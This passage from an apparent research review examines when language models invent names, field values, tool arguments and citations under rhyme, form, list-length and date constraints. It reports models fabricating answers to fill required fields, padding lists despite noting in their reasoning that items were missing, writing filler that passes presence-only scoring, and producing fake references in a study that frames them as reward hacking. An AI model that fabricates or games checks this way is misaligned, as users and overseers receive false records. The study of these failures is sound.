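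The other reason is that some of the banned names were real, so removing them lowers the percentage even if the model invents nothing. "Leo" accounts for 16.6% of the characters in the French stories. If a ban removed every Leo and left the other names in their original proportions, the listed share would fall from 75.7% to about 71%. Banning other real names would lower it further. Invented names such as Zorvath certainly account for some of the drop, but the study does not measure how much.

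Mozo Quesada and colleagues developed the method used for the last column of the table. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, giving each set a probability. A program then picks the most probable set in which no name has been used for more than 2% of characters. The chance that two randomly chosen characters shared a name was 7.3% without a rule, about 1.6% under the ban and 0.4% with the new method. Even so, the German stories kept nearly their original share of listed names. Avoiding familiar names therefore doesn't have to mean inventing new ones, and much depends on how the rule is applied.

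None of these invented names was an error, because a short story can have a hero called Zorvath and its characters had no true names for the models to get wrong. Denise's limerick is different, because the request said that she grew up in Leicester. But rhyme, like the ban in the study, can rule out the most likely names. It rules out far more than twenty, because most British towns, including Leicester, cannot end a line that must rhyme with "peace". If banning twenty names can shift a model towards unlisted ones, rhyme might do so more strongly, but the study did not test this.

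### Accuracy in a borrowed style

Verse differs from a staff profile in vocabulary and tone as well as rhyme, and the change of style alone might reduce accuracy. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, studied this in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, an older open model. They steered it towards the style of Shakespeare or of the classic Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*, and used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Asked which birds can add up numbers as well as humans, a model steered towards Shakespeare replied that "fowls of the feathered sort" could.

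The researchers set the style by changing the model's internal activity rather than by prompting. They recorded that activity on plain and stylised answers, took the average difference, and added it to the activity while the model wrote. They did the same with true and false answers, which gave them one direction for style and another for truth. The two directions were nearly unrelated in most of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They overlapped more in heads that were sensitive to both style and truth, so pushing the model towards a Shakespearean style could also shift it along the direction for truth.

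Their remedy, StyliTruth, removes from the truth direction the part it shares with style, then adjusts the two separately. With the Chinese style, 50% of answers were both true and informative, compared with 32% without the separation step. This is reasonable evidence that the overlap causes some of the loss in truthfulness in this model.

How much accuracy the style itself costs is less clear:

| Steering method | Chinese: in style | Chinese: true | English: in style | English: true |
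|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM-Steer | 8% | 61% | 39% | 31% |
| ITI | 98% | 11% | 99% | 22% |
| DRESS | 99% | 35% | 98% | 35% |
| StyliTruth | 91% | 51% | 98% | 42% |

The Chinese results suggest a trade-off between style and truth, because the method that barely changed the style gave the most true answers. The English results don't fit that pattern, since LM-Steer produced the weakest style but fewer true answers than DRESS or StyliTruth. The comparison also leaves out the unedited model, so some of the loss of true answers could come from interfering with the model's activity, whatever the style.

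The results from Shen and colleagues are weak evidence about Polreese, because someone who asks a chatbot for a limerick does not edit its internal activity, and TruthfulQA does not count invented names. The results do support including unrhymed verse in the comparison, as in the test of Denise's limerick.

### An experiment on names in rhyme

The missing experiment would take the same facts and ask for them in four forms. For Denise, the requests could look like this:

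| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Prose | A profile of about 35 words |
| Unrhymed verse | Five short lines that do not rhyme |
| Easy rhyme | A limerick that begins "Denise from accounts, in her chair" |
| Hard rhyme | A limerick that begins "Denise from accounts, at her desk" |

"Chair" rhymes with "care", "fair", "there" and dozens of other common words, while "desk" has few rhymes apart from words like "grotesque" and "picturesque". Researchers could grade how hard a word is to rhyme by counting its rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary, but they should first remove the names. If surnames make up two-fifths of the entries, a word with few ordinary rhymes could look easy.

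The facts would come from about 140 short fact sheets about employees, each giving a job, a real hometown and a colleague's name. The employees would be fictional, so the model could not have learned about them in training. Every request would ask for the same facts and state that the text is for a staff page and must be accurate, because otherwise an invented place name in a limerick might be a legitimate joke.

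Scorers would list every person and place that a text connects with the employee and mark any that are not on the fact sheet. The main result would be the share of texts with at least one unmatched name. Checking the unmatched names against a gazetteer or name register would then separate real ones, like Nice, from probably invented ones, like Polreese. Someone else could first rewrite each claim as a plain sentence, such as "She grew up in Polreese," so that the scorers wouldn't know which version they were judging.

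The number of texts depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. Suppose that 5% of the prose profiles and 15% of the hard-rhyme limericks contain an unmatched name. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the number of texts per version is

n = (1.96 √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85))² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

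The 0.10 is the average of the two rates. At 140 texts per version, four versions would take 560 texts for each model. These rates are assumptions, and if the true rates were 1% and 3%, which is quite possible for a current model with the facts in front of it, each version would need about 770 texts. Comparing all three kinds of verse with prose would also require a stricter significance level, which raises the 140 to roughly 190. The formula treats the texts as independent, so 140 different fact sheets are much better than 14 sheets with ten runs each.

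*Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) examined 5,760 poems from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. About 90% had at least one end rhyme, compared with 65% of poems by human authors, and rhyme appeared even in types of poem that do not call for it. If current models do the same, researchers would need a program to check that poems meant to be unrhymed contain no rhymes. When Walsh and colleagues asked for a limerick, the typical response ran to 25 lines because the models often wrote several in a row. Longer texts have more room for names, so researchers should request a single limerick and compare the lengths of the responses.

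Some of the limericks will fail to rhyme, especially in the hard version, but they should stay in the main count. If models often manage a difficult rhyme only by inventing a name, discarding the failures would inflate the share of limericks that contain inventions. The researchers could report a separate figure for the limericks that rhyme.

If unmatched names were equally common in all three kinds of verse and rarer in prose, the likely cause would be poetic style or line length. If they were rare in unrhymed verse, more common with the easy rhyme and most common with the hard one, that would be strong evidence that a shortage of rhymes causes the invention. A high rate in prose as well would mean that the model often departs from the fact sheet regardless of form. A fifth version could add a rhyme checker like the Greek one, to test whether repeated rejection makes a model more likely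 to invent a name.

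## Testing for invented values in forms with required fields

How often a required field makes a model invent an answer depends on the model and the type of field. None of the direct comparisons between forms and prose included a name field.

### The same question in prose and in two forms

Usman gave the models forty social media posts without the replies, on subjects such as health, city policy and parenting, and asked how people were reacting. The form with escape values let a model choose "insufficient evidence" instead of a sentiment and enter null for the themes and the quotation. The form without them required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

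The table gives the share of answers that described reactions the model had no way of knowing.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
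| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 answers, except Opus's figures for forms, which each come from 53. The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5. It invented nothing when the form had escape values, so the cause was the requirement to answer, not the JSON format itself. The 95% confidence intervals for its rate of invented values are 0–13% in prose and 91–100% in forms without escape values, so chance can't explain the gap.

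Most of the other models invented reactions whatever the format. Four small open models that the table leaves out did so in at least 98% of their prose answers and in all of their forms. The simple average invention rate over all thirteen models rises only from 75% in prose to 85% in the form without escape values. Usman writes that the form itself causes hallucination, which fits the results for GPT-5.5 but not for Sonnet.

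Small differences between the prose column and the other two mean little, because a program scored the forms while another language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers, but the agreement corrected for chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Usman also reached the commercial models through their makers' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions. Newer models have replaced all four commercial models, and the largest open model had 26 billion parameters, so these percentages are a poor guide to the best current systems.

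### Fixed lists and text fields

Usman's second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each gave details such as the ticket's priority and the number of earlier contacts, but instead of the customer's words it had the note "call audio not transcribed". GPT-5.5 again invented something in every form without escape values, and nothing in prose or in forms with them. The inventions were concentrated in one field:

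| Field | Type of entry | Forms with an invention |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One choice from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Any text | 0 of 20 |

In the quotation field, the model wrote entries such as "no quote available". Usman attributes this to text fields having room for a disclaimer, which fixed lists lack. He groups lists with a minimum length with fixed lists, but their result of 3 out of 20 is much closer to the result for free text.

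Another possible explanation is that the sentiment was the easiest field to guess, because a customer who has called three times about a high-priority problem is probably "frustrated". The ticket contained no clues to the customer's exact words. A field with a fixed list of options and no such clues, such as the customer's home region, would help to separate the two explanations, but the test did not include one.

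Enforcing the schema would not prevent this error, because "frustrated" is one of the allowed values. In its guide to structured outputs, OpenAI tells developers that they need not worry about a missing required key or a value from outside a fixed list.

The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet refused to fill in the form without escape values in all 20 trials, although Sonnet had invented reactions in 90% of the forms about social media posts. A model's behaviour on one form is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Usman suggests that training may lead models to treat inventing a customer's words as more harmful than summarising a crowd's reactions. When he supplied the transcripts, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals depended on the transcripts being missing.

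### Instructions and refusals

Usman also tried telling the models not to infer sentiment and to state when they had no data on reactions. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. In the form without escape values, it made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4 invented values every time without the instruction, but with it stopped entirely and returned a form full of nulls. Opus rarely invented anything with or without the instruction.

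He ran only ten trials per model, and a model that invented a value in all ten could still have a true invention rate as low as about 72%. The test can therefore show that the instruction did not solve the problem for GPT-5.5, but it cannot rule out that the instruction had some effect.

Refusing to fill in a form also causes problems. Haiku refused all 40 forms about social media posts that had no escape values, and Opus refused 39 of 53. Both wrote prose instead, which a program expecting JSON could not parse. On the tickets, Opus returned valid JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. The layout didn't match the schema, but a program could still detect the refusal and record why. In the main test, GPT-5.5 with escape values was the only combination of model and format that produced no inventions and no broken forms.

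### Whether models use an escape value

In the main test, GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every form, Opus in 91%, Haiku in 42%, Gemma 4 26B in 40% and Sonnet in 10%. None of the other eight open models exceeded 8%. The result for Gemma 4 26B contradicts Usman's statement that all nine open models ignored the option. That model also invented less in forms with escape values than in prose. The smaller Gemma 4 e4B invented more in these forms than in prose. It noted that information was missing in about a third of its prose answers, but in only 8% of the forms with escape values.

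Usman then repeated the test on five open models with enforced decoding, which prevented them from refusing in prose. The models invented reactions in 98% to 100% of forms without an escape value and in all 200 forms with one. None of those 200 forms used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quoted reaction, but 12 used it for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman takes this to mean that the models recognized the option but did not use it where that would have meant giving no answer. Twelve entries, nine from Qwen 2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, are weak evidence for that conclusion.

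The enforced test also can't show that enforcement makes a model invent things when it otherwise wouldn't, because all five models tested had already invented reactions in at least 82% of their prose answers. The test didn't include GPT-5.5, the model the form affected most.

Open models did better in *Padding to k*, where Barali and Paudel asked eight of them to list items from 558 real documents, such as the requests in an email or the people in a Wikipedia sentence. On 105 of the documents there was nothing to list:

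| Schema for the list | Answers with at least one entry |
|---|---|
| No minimum length | 35% |
| Minimum of one, which the model could break | 42% |
| Minimum of one, enforced | 82% |
| Minimum of one, enforced, with "N/A" permitted | 30% |

The escape value more than cancelled the effect of the enforced minimum, but its success depended on the model. Barali and Paudel also set higher minimum list lengths, using documents with too few items to reach them. Even with "N/A" permitted, 24% of the lists from Ministral 3 14B and 30% of those from Gemma 4 31B had too many entries, compared with 83% from Qwen3.5 2B and 90% from Qwen3.5 0.8B. The two Qwen models had also ignored the escape value in Usman's test.

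Most of the other models in *Padding to k* were larger than Usman's, which probably explains part of the difference. The prompt may also have helped, since it included an explicit instruction to use "N/A" when information was not available.

### Lists of names

A list of people with a minimum length is the closest thing to a required name field in these studies. Barali and Paudel compared schemas with and without a minimum of three or five entries, using documents that contained fewer items. Across all nine document types, showing the models a minimum raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. Enforcing it raised the share to 90.1%, which was close to inevitable because the software almost never allowed a shorter list.

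Most of the surplus entries were real text from the document. Qwen3.5 9B, for example, had to find three requests in an email that contained only one, and it filled the other two places with a remark that asked for nothing and the sign-off, "Thanks, Alan". When the minimum was unenforced, only about a quarter of the surplus entries were invented, after correction for labelling errors. Checking that each entry appears in the source would catch nearly all the invented entries, but it would miss real text that isn't a request, such as the sign-off.

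The minimum added only 0.07 names per list of people, compared with 0.62 entries across all types of document. When Qwen3.5 2B had to find five people in a sentence that mentioned two, it listed both and added the "Romanian Writers' Society", a real organisation from the same sentence. This is evidence that models don't readily make up a person to fill a space. But the models were instructed to copy names as written and could list fewer people than the minimum. A form with a required field for an employee's manager and no list of candidates might produce more inventions.

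Many software libraries return an invalid form to the model with an error message. When Barali and Paudel sent short lists back once in this way, the share of returned lists with too many entries rose from 10% to 69% for Qwen3.5 9B, and from 14% to 78% for Kimi K3, a larger open model. The Greek rhyme checker also sent a draft back until its form was right.

When reasoning was turned on, the share of Qwen3.5 9B's lists that had too many entries rose from about 45% to more than 80%. In nearly nine out of ten of those cases, the model noted in its reasoning that the document had too few items but filled the list anyway.

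### Identifiers and other arguments in function calls

A function call is also a form, with arguments that a chatbot fills in when it queries a database or books a flight. The developer marks some of them as required. Arguments are often names and identifiers, so tests of function calls resemble the case of the invented town more closely than tests of sentiment do.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory assistant that ran on Qwen3 32B and had twelve tools whose arguments accepted any text. When someone asked about faults at the bonding station, the assistant made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database found no matching rows, and the assistant reported that the station had no faults. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. Nobody ran a prose version for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment whether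 the form caused the model to invent them.

Specialised agents can do much better. *System 1 agents* (2026) gives results for six agents that made about 1,800 calls each. When a request left out a required value, none filled the gap with a value that had no source. But each agent filled it between two and six times with a value written elsewhere, which is the same kind of error as listing a writers' society among the people.

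In multi-step tasks, a model may also use a value before obtaining it. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) found that this accounted for over 66% of failures in every model it covered. In some of those failures, the model may have done steps in the wrong order rather than invented a value.

Anthropic's advice to developers agrees with Usman's results for one model but not for another. According to *Tool use with Claude*, Opus is much more likely to notice a missing required argument and ask for it, while Sonnet may infer a value. *Define tools* warns that Haiku models may also infer missing arguments, yet Haiku refused every one of Usman's forms that lacked escape values, perhaps because the forms covered the moods and words of strangers, and an ordinary function call usually requires less sensitive information.

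Results from studies of function calls are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what a model should do when it lacks a required value. Usman counts "no quote available" as honest. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, counts placeholders such as "UNKNOWN" and "N/A" as fabricated, because the assistant should have asked the caller. *SO-Bench* (2025) tells models that cannot extract a value to enter "#" in a required text field, or the first option in a fixed list with no default. On Usman's form, a model that followed the list rule would enter the first sentiment listed, which he would count as invented.

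A model may also fill a required field with meaningless filler. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, gave small models a task that required a web search and an email. Under enforced decoding, Llama 3.2 1B produced both calls with every argument present, but the body of the email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The output received full marks because the scoring checked only whether the arguments were present.

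### Fields whose answers are in the source

The results look very different when the source contains the answers. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on forms about Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. For three of the models, they compared a schema in the prompt with the same schema enforced by the provider, using 115 meeting transcripts:

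| Model | Correct values, prompted | Correct values, enforced | Valid forms, prompted | Valid forms, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Enforcement changed accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and accuracy rose or fell with the number of valid forms. Every value in an invalid form scored zero, so dividing accuracy by the share of valid forms gives a rough accuracy for the valid forms alone. That figure changed by less than one point for each model, for example from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In these tests, enforcement seems to have affected how many forms were usable but not how truthful the entries were.

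The accuracy figures are low partly because the scoring was strict. An entry of "United States" got no credit if the expected answer was "American", and neither did a correct list in the wrong order. The best model got 83% of values right on the Wikipedia passages. Some errors distorted information in the source. In one meeting the target market was people aged "15 to 35 years", but a model entered "25 to 35". These results don't show what the models would have done with a field whose value was missing from the source.

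Enforcement helped small models more. When Chavan tested five models with at most four billion parameters, enforcement raised the share of valid forms to 100% for all five. For Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the score for correct content from 0.77 to as much as 0.99. Part of the gain came from fixing simple type errors, such as a price written as text instead of a number.

Long, complicated forms can fail altogether. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models 35 PDF documents and asked them to fill in forms with 12 to 369 kinds of field. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of the forms were valid. With each provider's schema enforcement switched on, 37% were valid, mainly because the providers' software rejected some schemas before the models wrote anything. No model produced a valid form for the 369-field schema with either method.

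With enforcement, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 87% to 70% on credit agreements but rose from 0% to 32% on research papers, for which it had produced no valid forms without enforcement. Ferguson and colleagues count leaving out a value that exists as an omission, and supplying one where the document has none as a hallucination. Their main results combine the two in a single pass rate, so it can't be used to measure how often models invent values.

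A second, unrelated benchmark has the same name. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, used 370 business documents, including 169 scanned forms that people had checked by hand. They describe inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic failure on dense forms. This is useful evidence that the problem occurs on real paperwork, but their headline scores also mix blank fields with filled ones. (The system that came first belongs to the researchers' own company.)

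### The dispute over format and reasoning

Much of the earlier research on formats was about whether JSON makes models worse at reasoning. In 2024, *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Tam and colleagues reported large losses on reasoning tasks, with stricter formats causing bigger ones. Other researchers questioned the size of the effect. A later study, summarised in Fan's *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

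Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, settled much of the argument by measuring the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. For six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems, requesting a format lowered scores by about 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. The scores of three newer commercial models fell little or not at all when the format was requested but not enforced. Open models regained most of the lost points if they could answer freely first and fill in the form afterwards.

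Fan also found that difficulty matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did equally well on hard mathematics problems with and without a detailed JSON form, but Haiku 4.5 fell from 89% to 53% with the form, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. Haiku had shown no loss in Lee and colleagues' tests, even though those problems were harder for it on average, so difficulty alone can't explain the drop. Even Opus 4.7 lost about five points on competition problems.

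These errors occur when a model works out an answer that exists. GPT-5.5 had no answer to work out when it described nonexistent replies. Its rate of invention rose from 2% to 100%, a far larger change than any in the dispute over reasoning.

### A birthplace field for Denise

The studies conflict less than they seem to. If a staff note says that Denise grew up in Leicester, the model will normally give "Leicester" as her birthplace, and any sensible schema allows that answer. Enforcing the schema therefore changes little, as Singh and colleagues found. If the note gives no birthplace, the result depends largely on whether the schema allows the model to mark it as unknown and whether the model does so. The last column below is inferred, because nobody has tested a birthplace field in this way.

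| Birthplace field | Closest result | Likely entry when the note is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Any text | GPT-5.5 never invented a customer's words, but five small open models always invented a reaction | "Not stated" from a strong model, perhaps Polreese from a weak one |
| Fixed list of towns | GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for every missing call | A real town with no basis in the note |
| Fixed list of towns plus "not stated" | GPT-5.5 and Opus nearly always used an escape value, while small open models rarely did | "Not stated" from a strong model, a real town from a weak one |

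A fixed list of towns would keep the invented town Polreese out of the records, but a wrong entry would then be harder to spot, because every town on the list exists.

The number of false records also depends on how often the information is missing. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 staff notes give no birthplace, and that the model invents one in 90% of those cases. Then 45 of the department's records, or 4.5%, contain an invented birthplace. A benchmark like Singh and colleagues', in which every field has an answer, would miss all 45, while a test like Usman's, in which none does, would give a rate of 90%.

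## Testing for invented authors and journals in reference lists

A reference has fields for the authors, title, journal and year. References are a good test of invention because researchers can check thousands of them against public indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex. Researchers can also separately vary a request's surface constraints, such as APA or IEEE citation style, and its content constraints, such as "journal articles only" and "published since 2021".

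### Which parts of a reference models invent

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. Fifty of the removed references were themselves fake, so those passages had no original to recover, but any existing paper a model named counted as real. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that matched no indexed paper. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

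Even when the paper existed, the reference was often wrong. Among references with a real title and a working identifier, the journal was correct in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the model named the right first author and invented the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers about equally often, in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus got those papers' authors right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet only 28.7%. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

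Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented papers, 10.2%. It declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and when it did answer, 21.3% of its references were invented.

Invented journals seem to be less common than invented articles. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study in which every fabricated reference combined a real journal with a nonexistent article. This is probably because a journal's name appears in the training text thousands of times, while an article's full author list may appear only a few times. So finding the journal in a library catalogue is no evidence that the article exists.

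False references also appear in published papers. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. One paper cited an untraceable article by "Alex Brown and James Wilson" on protecting source code. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers on computing education, including one with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors. But people made mistakes in references long before chatbots, so a false reference doesn't prove a model wrote it.

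### Asking for references at all

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, gave twelve open models the same 900 questions about law, medicine and science under several prompts. A third of the questions had no correct reference. Nine of the models had gone through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. When the prompt asked these nine for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated or misused reference rose from 34.2% to 73.7%. Without a later correction to the checking procedure, the figures were 31.7% and 57.2%.

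In case a request for sources caused more errors by making answers longer, Naboulsi included a prompt that asked for an answer of similar length without mentioning sources. Answers to this prompt contained false references less often than answers to the request for sources, by 28.4 percentage points with the correction and 12.6 without it. But an answer counted as false if any of its references was false, and the request for citations raised the average number of references per answer from 0.87 to 1.48 across all twelve models. Part of the difference could therefore come from the larger number of references.

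Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models questions without requesting references and found no formal citations in the 3,030 responses. In Naboulsi's study, about two-thirds of the answers to the plain prompt contained a formal citation, probably because many of the questions called for a publication or a court case. Without a request for references there is usually no reference to check, so neither result shows that the models would have described the same papers truthfully in prose.

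Newer models may cite more often even when they cannot look anything up. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer models gave many more references, so their answers contained more false ones on average, even where the proportion of false ones had not risen. The paper suggests, but did not test, that this happens because developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. Without the tools, the models would keep citing and invent the sources.

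### Citation style and the length of the list

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, tested the effect of layout most directly. They asked nine open models for references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles and in lists of 5, 10 and 15. Each model had no search access and produced about 12,000 references.

Citation style had no statistically significant effect on error rates. For every field, the rates of any two styles differed by less than four percentage points. Author lists, for example, were wrong in 86% of references in the AMA style and in 89% in APA, Chicago and several others.

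This experiment tested layout only narrowly, because the models had to put every answer into the same JSON form, whatever the citation style. The form had fields for title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). The models never had to lay out a complete APA entry, and Chen and colleagues did not run a version without the form. The result shows that naming a different style makes little difference, but it doesn't show that every layout is harmless.

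The length of the list mattered more. The table shows the percentage of correct entries for four of the models.

| Model | Authors, list of 5 | Authors, list of 15 | Titles, list of 5 | Titles, list of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.0% | 13.1% | 45.8% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 15.5% | 9.1% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 15.4% | 8.2% | 52.7% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 13.3% | 45.5% | 35.8% |

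The author field was the least accurate for all nine models at every length. The first two references in a list were the most accurate, apparently because models begin with the papers they have learned best. Accuracy dropped sharply at the third reference and then stayed roughly level.

That pattern would make longer lists less accurate on average even if asking for more references had no other effect. If, for example, 60% of the first two titles and 30% of the rest are correct, the average is 42% for a list of five, 36% for ten, 34% for fifteen and 32% for thirty. The small difference between ten and thirty may be why Xu and colleagues found no consistent effect when they asked 13 models for 10, 20 or 30 references. But the pattern can't be the whole explanation, because the title accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct fell by almost nine points between lists of ten and fifteen, compared with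 two points in this example.

Longer reference lists are not always less reliable. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked models for either a paragraph with five references or a short survey of the field with eight. With the survey, the share of references the researchers could verify rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for Qwen 2.5 14B. The two prompts differed in task as well as length, so it isn't clear which caused the changes.

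Asking for a fixed number of papers can also force a model to continue after it has run out of real papers to list. Xu and colleagues' prompt required exactly the stated number and did not allow an empty list, much like the minimum list lengths in the tests of forms. None of these three studies compared "exactly ten" with "up to ten", so they did not measure the effect of the fixed number.

Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen3-30B before and after instruction training and found about the same citation accuracy. Naboulsi found far more false references after post-training, but some of the models without post-training in that study cited nothing in about 80% to 95% of their answers. Chen's study used a form that required both versions to give references. Together, these results suggest that post-training changes how often a model cites more than how accurately it cites.

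### Signals of error inside the model

A reference can have the right title and the wrong authors, so Chen and colleagues asked whether each kind of error produces a distinct pattern of activity inside the model. They fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the most accurate of the nine models, and recorded its internal activity as it processed each field. For each field, they then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish correct entries from false ones.

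The researchers scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen false entry above a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on their own fields but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. A probe that could detect invented authors was therefore little or no better than guessing at detecting invented titles.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately. A simpler possibility is that names, titles and years are such different kinds of text that a classifier trained on one would do poorly on another anyway. The probes transferred better between fields in a Mistral model, so the separation varies between models. The probes used completed references, so the test also can't show that the model registered an error before writing it.

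The researchers then looked for individual neurons linked to the errors. They measured how much each neuron contributed to the output of its layer:

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

The researchers calculated each neuron's contribution from its activity, the weights that carry that activity into the layer's output, and the output itself. From 1,769,472 neurons, they selected those whose contribution reliably rose when a reference field was false. They kept 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

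To test whether these neurons cause errors, the researchers had the model write new references while they silenced a field's neurons or multiplied their activity by four. As a control, they silenced the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in the field whose neurons they changed.

| Field | No change | Silenced | Multiplied by four | Random neurons silenced |
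|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 4.7% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 27.7% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 38.1% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse, which is decent evidence that they can cause errors. The evidence that silencing them helps is weaker, because titles and authors improved by about six points but years and venues got worse. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so six points is about six references and could be chance.

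The neurons also affected fields other than the ones they were labeled for. Silencing the title neurons raised the accuracy of years from 48.5% to 54.5%, and amplifying them reduced correct author lists to zero. The second effect is partly unavoidable because a nonexistent article has no true authors.

### A publication-year window

Zhao and colleagues gave four models 144 questions and asked for five references per answer, with and without a requirement that the references come from a stated range of years. The models had no access to search.

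| Model | Verified, any year | Verified, with the window | References outside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.6% |

The models nearly always gave a year inside the window, so a program that checked only the dates would have passed almost all of the references, even though far fewer were real.

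"Verified" has a particular meaning here. The researchers compared each reference with the closest record in two databases and computed a score:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

The letters stand for how well the title, authors, year and venue match, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference with a score of at least 0.85 counted as existing, and one below 0.60 as fabricated. Those in between were labelled "unresolved" and made up 36% to 61% of the total, depending on the model and prompt. When the researchers checked 35 unresolved references by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and they could not settle the other 15. The actual share of false references is therefore higher than the share labelled fabricated, but lower than the fabricated and unresolved shares combined.

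Putting recent dates on older papers to fit the window explains little of the drop in Claude Sonnet's verified references. A rise in the fabricated share from 15.7% to 34.7% accounts for most of that drop, and a real paper with only its year changed scores 0.85, so it could not be classed as fabricated. Checking by hand, the researchers found author lists assembled from surnames common in the field, and nonexistent titles attributed to real journals and conferences.

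A different extra instruction lowered the verified share by less. In this version, the researchers told the models not to claim access to memorised training documents, which left them free to cite any paper. Claude Sonnet's verified share fell from 38.1% to 34.9%, a difference that could be chance, and GPT-4o's fell from 23.5% to 17.5%.

The windows have a serious confound, though. They all ended in 2025, and half spanned five years or less, so the rule nearly always required recent work. Models' training text covers recent work least well, because some of it appeared after the text was collected and the rest had had less time to attract discussion and citations. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so its training text could not have included most papers from 2025.

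References with recent dates are more likely to be false, even when nobody asks for recent work. Xu and colleagues collected references from 13 models and found that 27.6% of those dated 2000 were false, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. But models also make up the dates, so some of this pattern may come from models putting recent years on invented papers.

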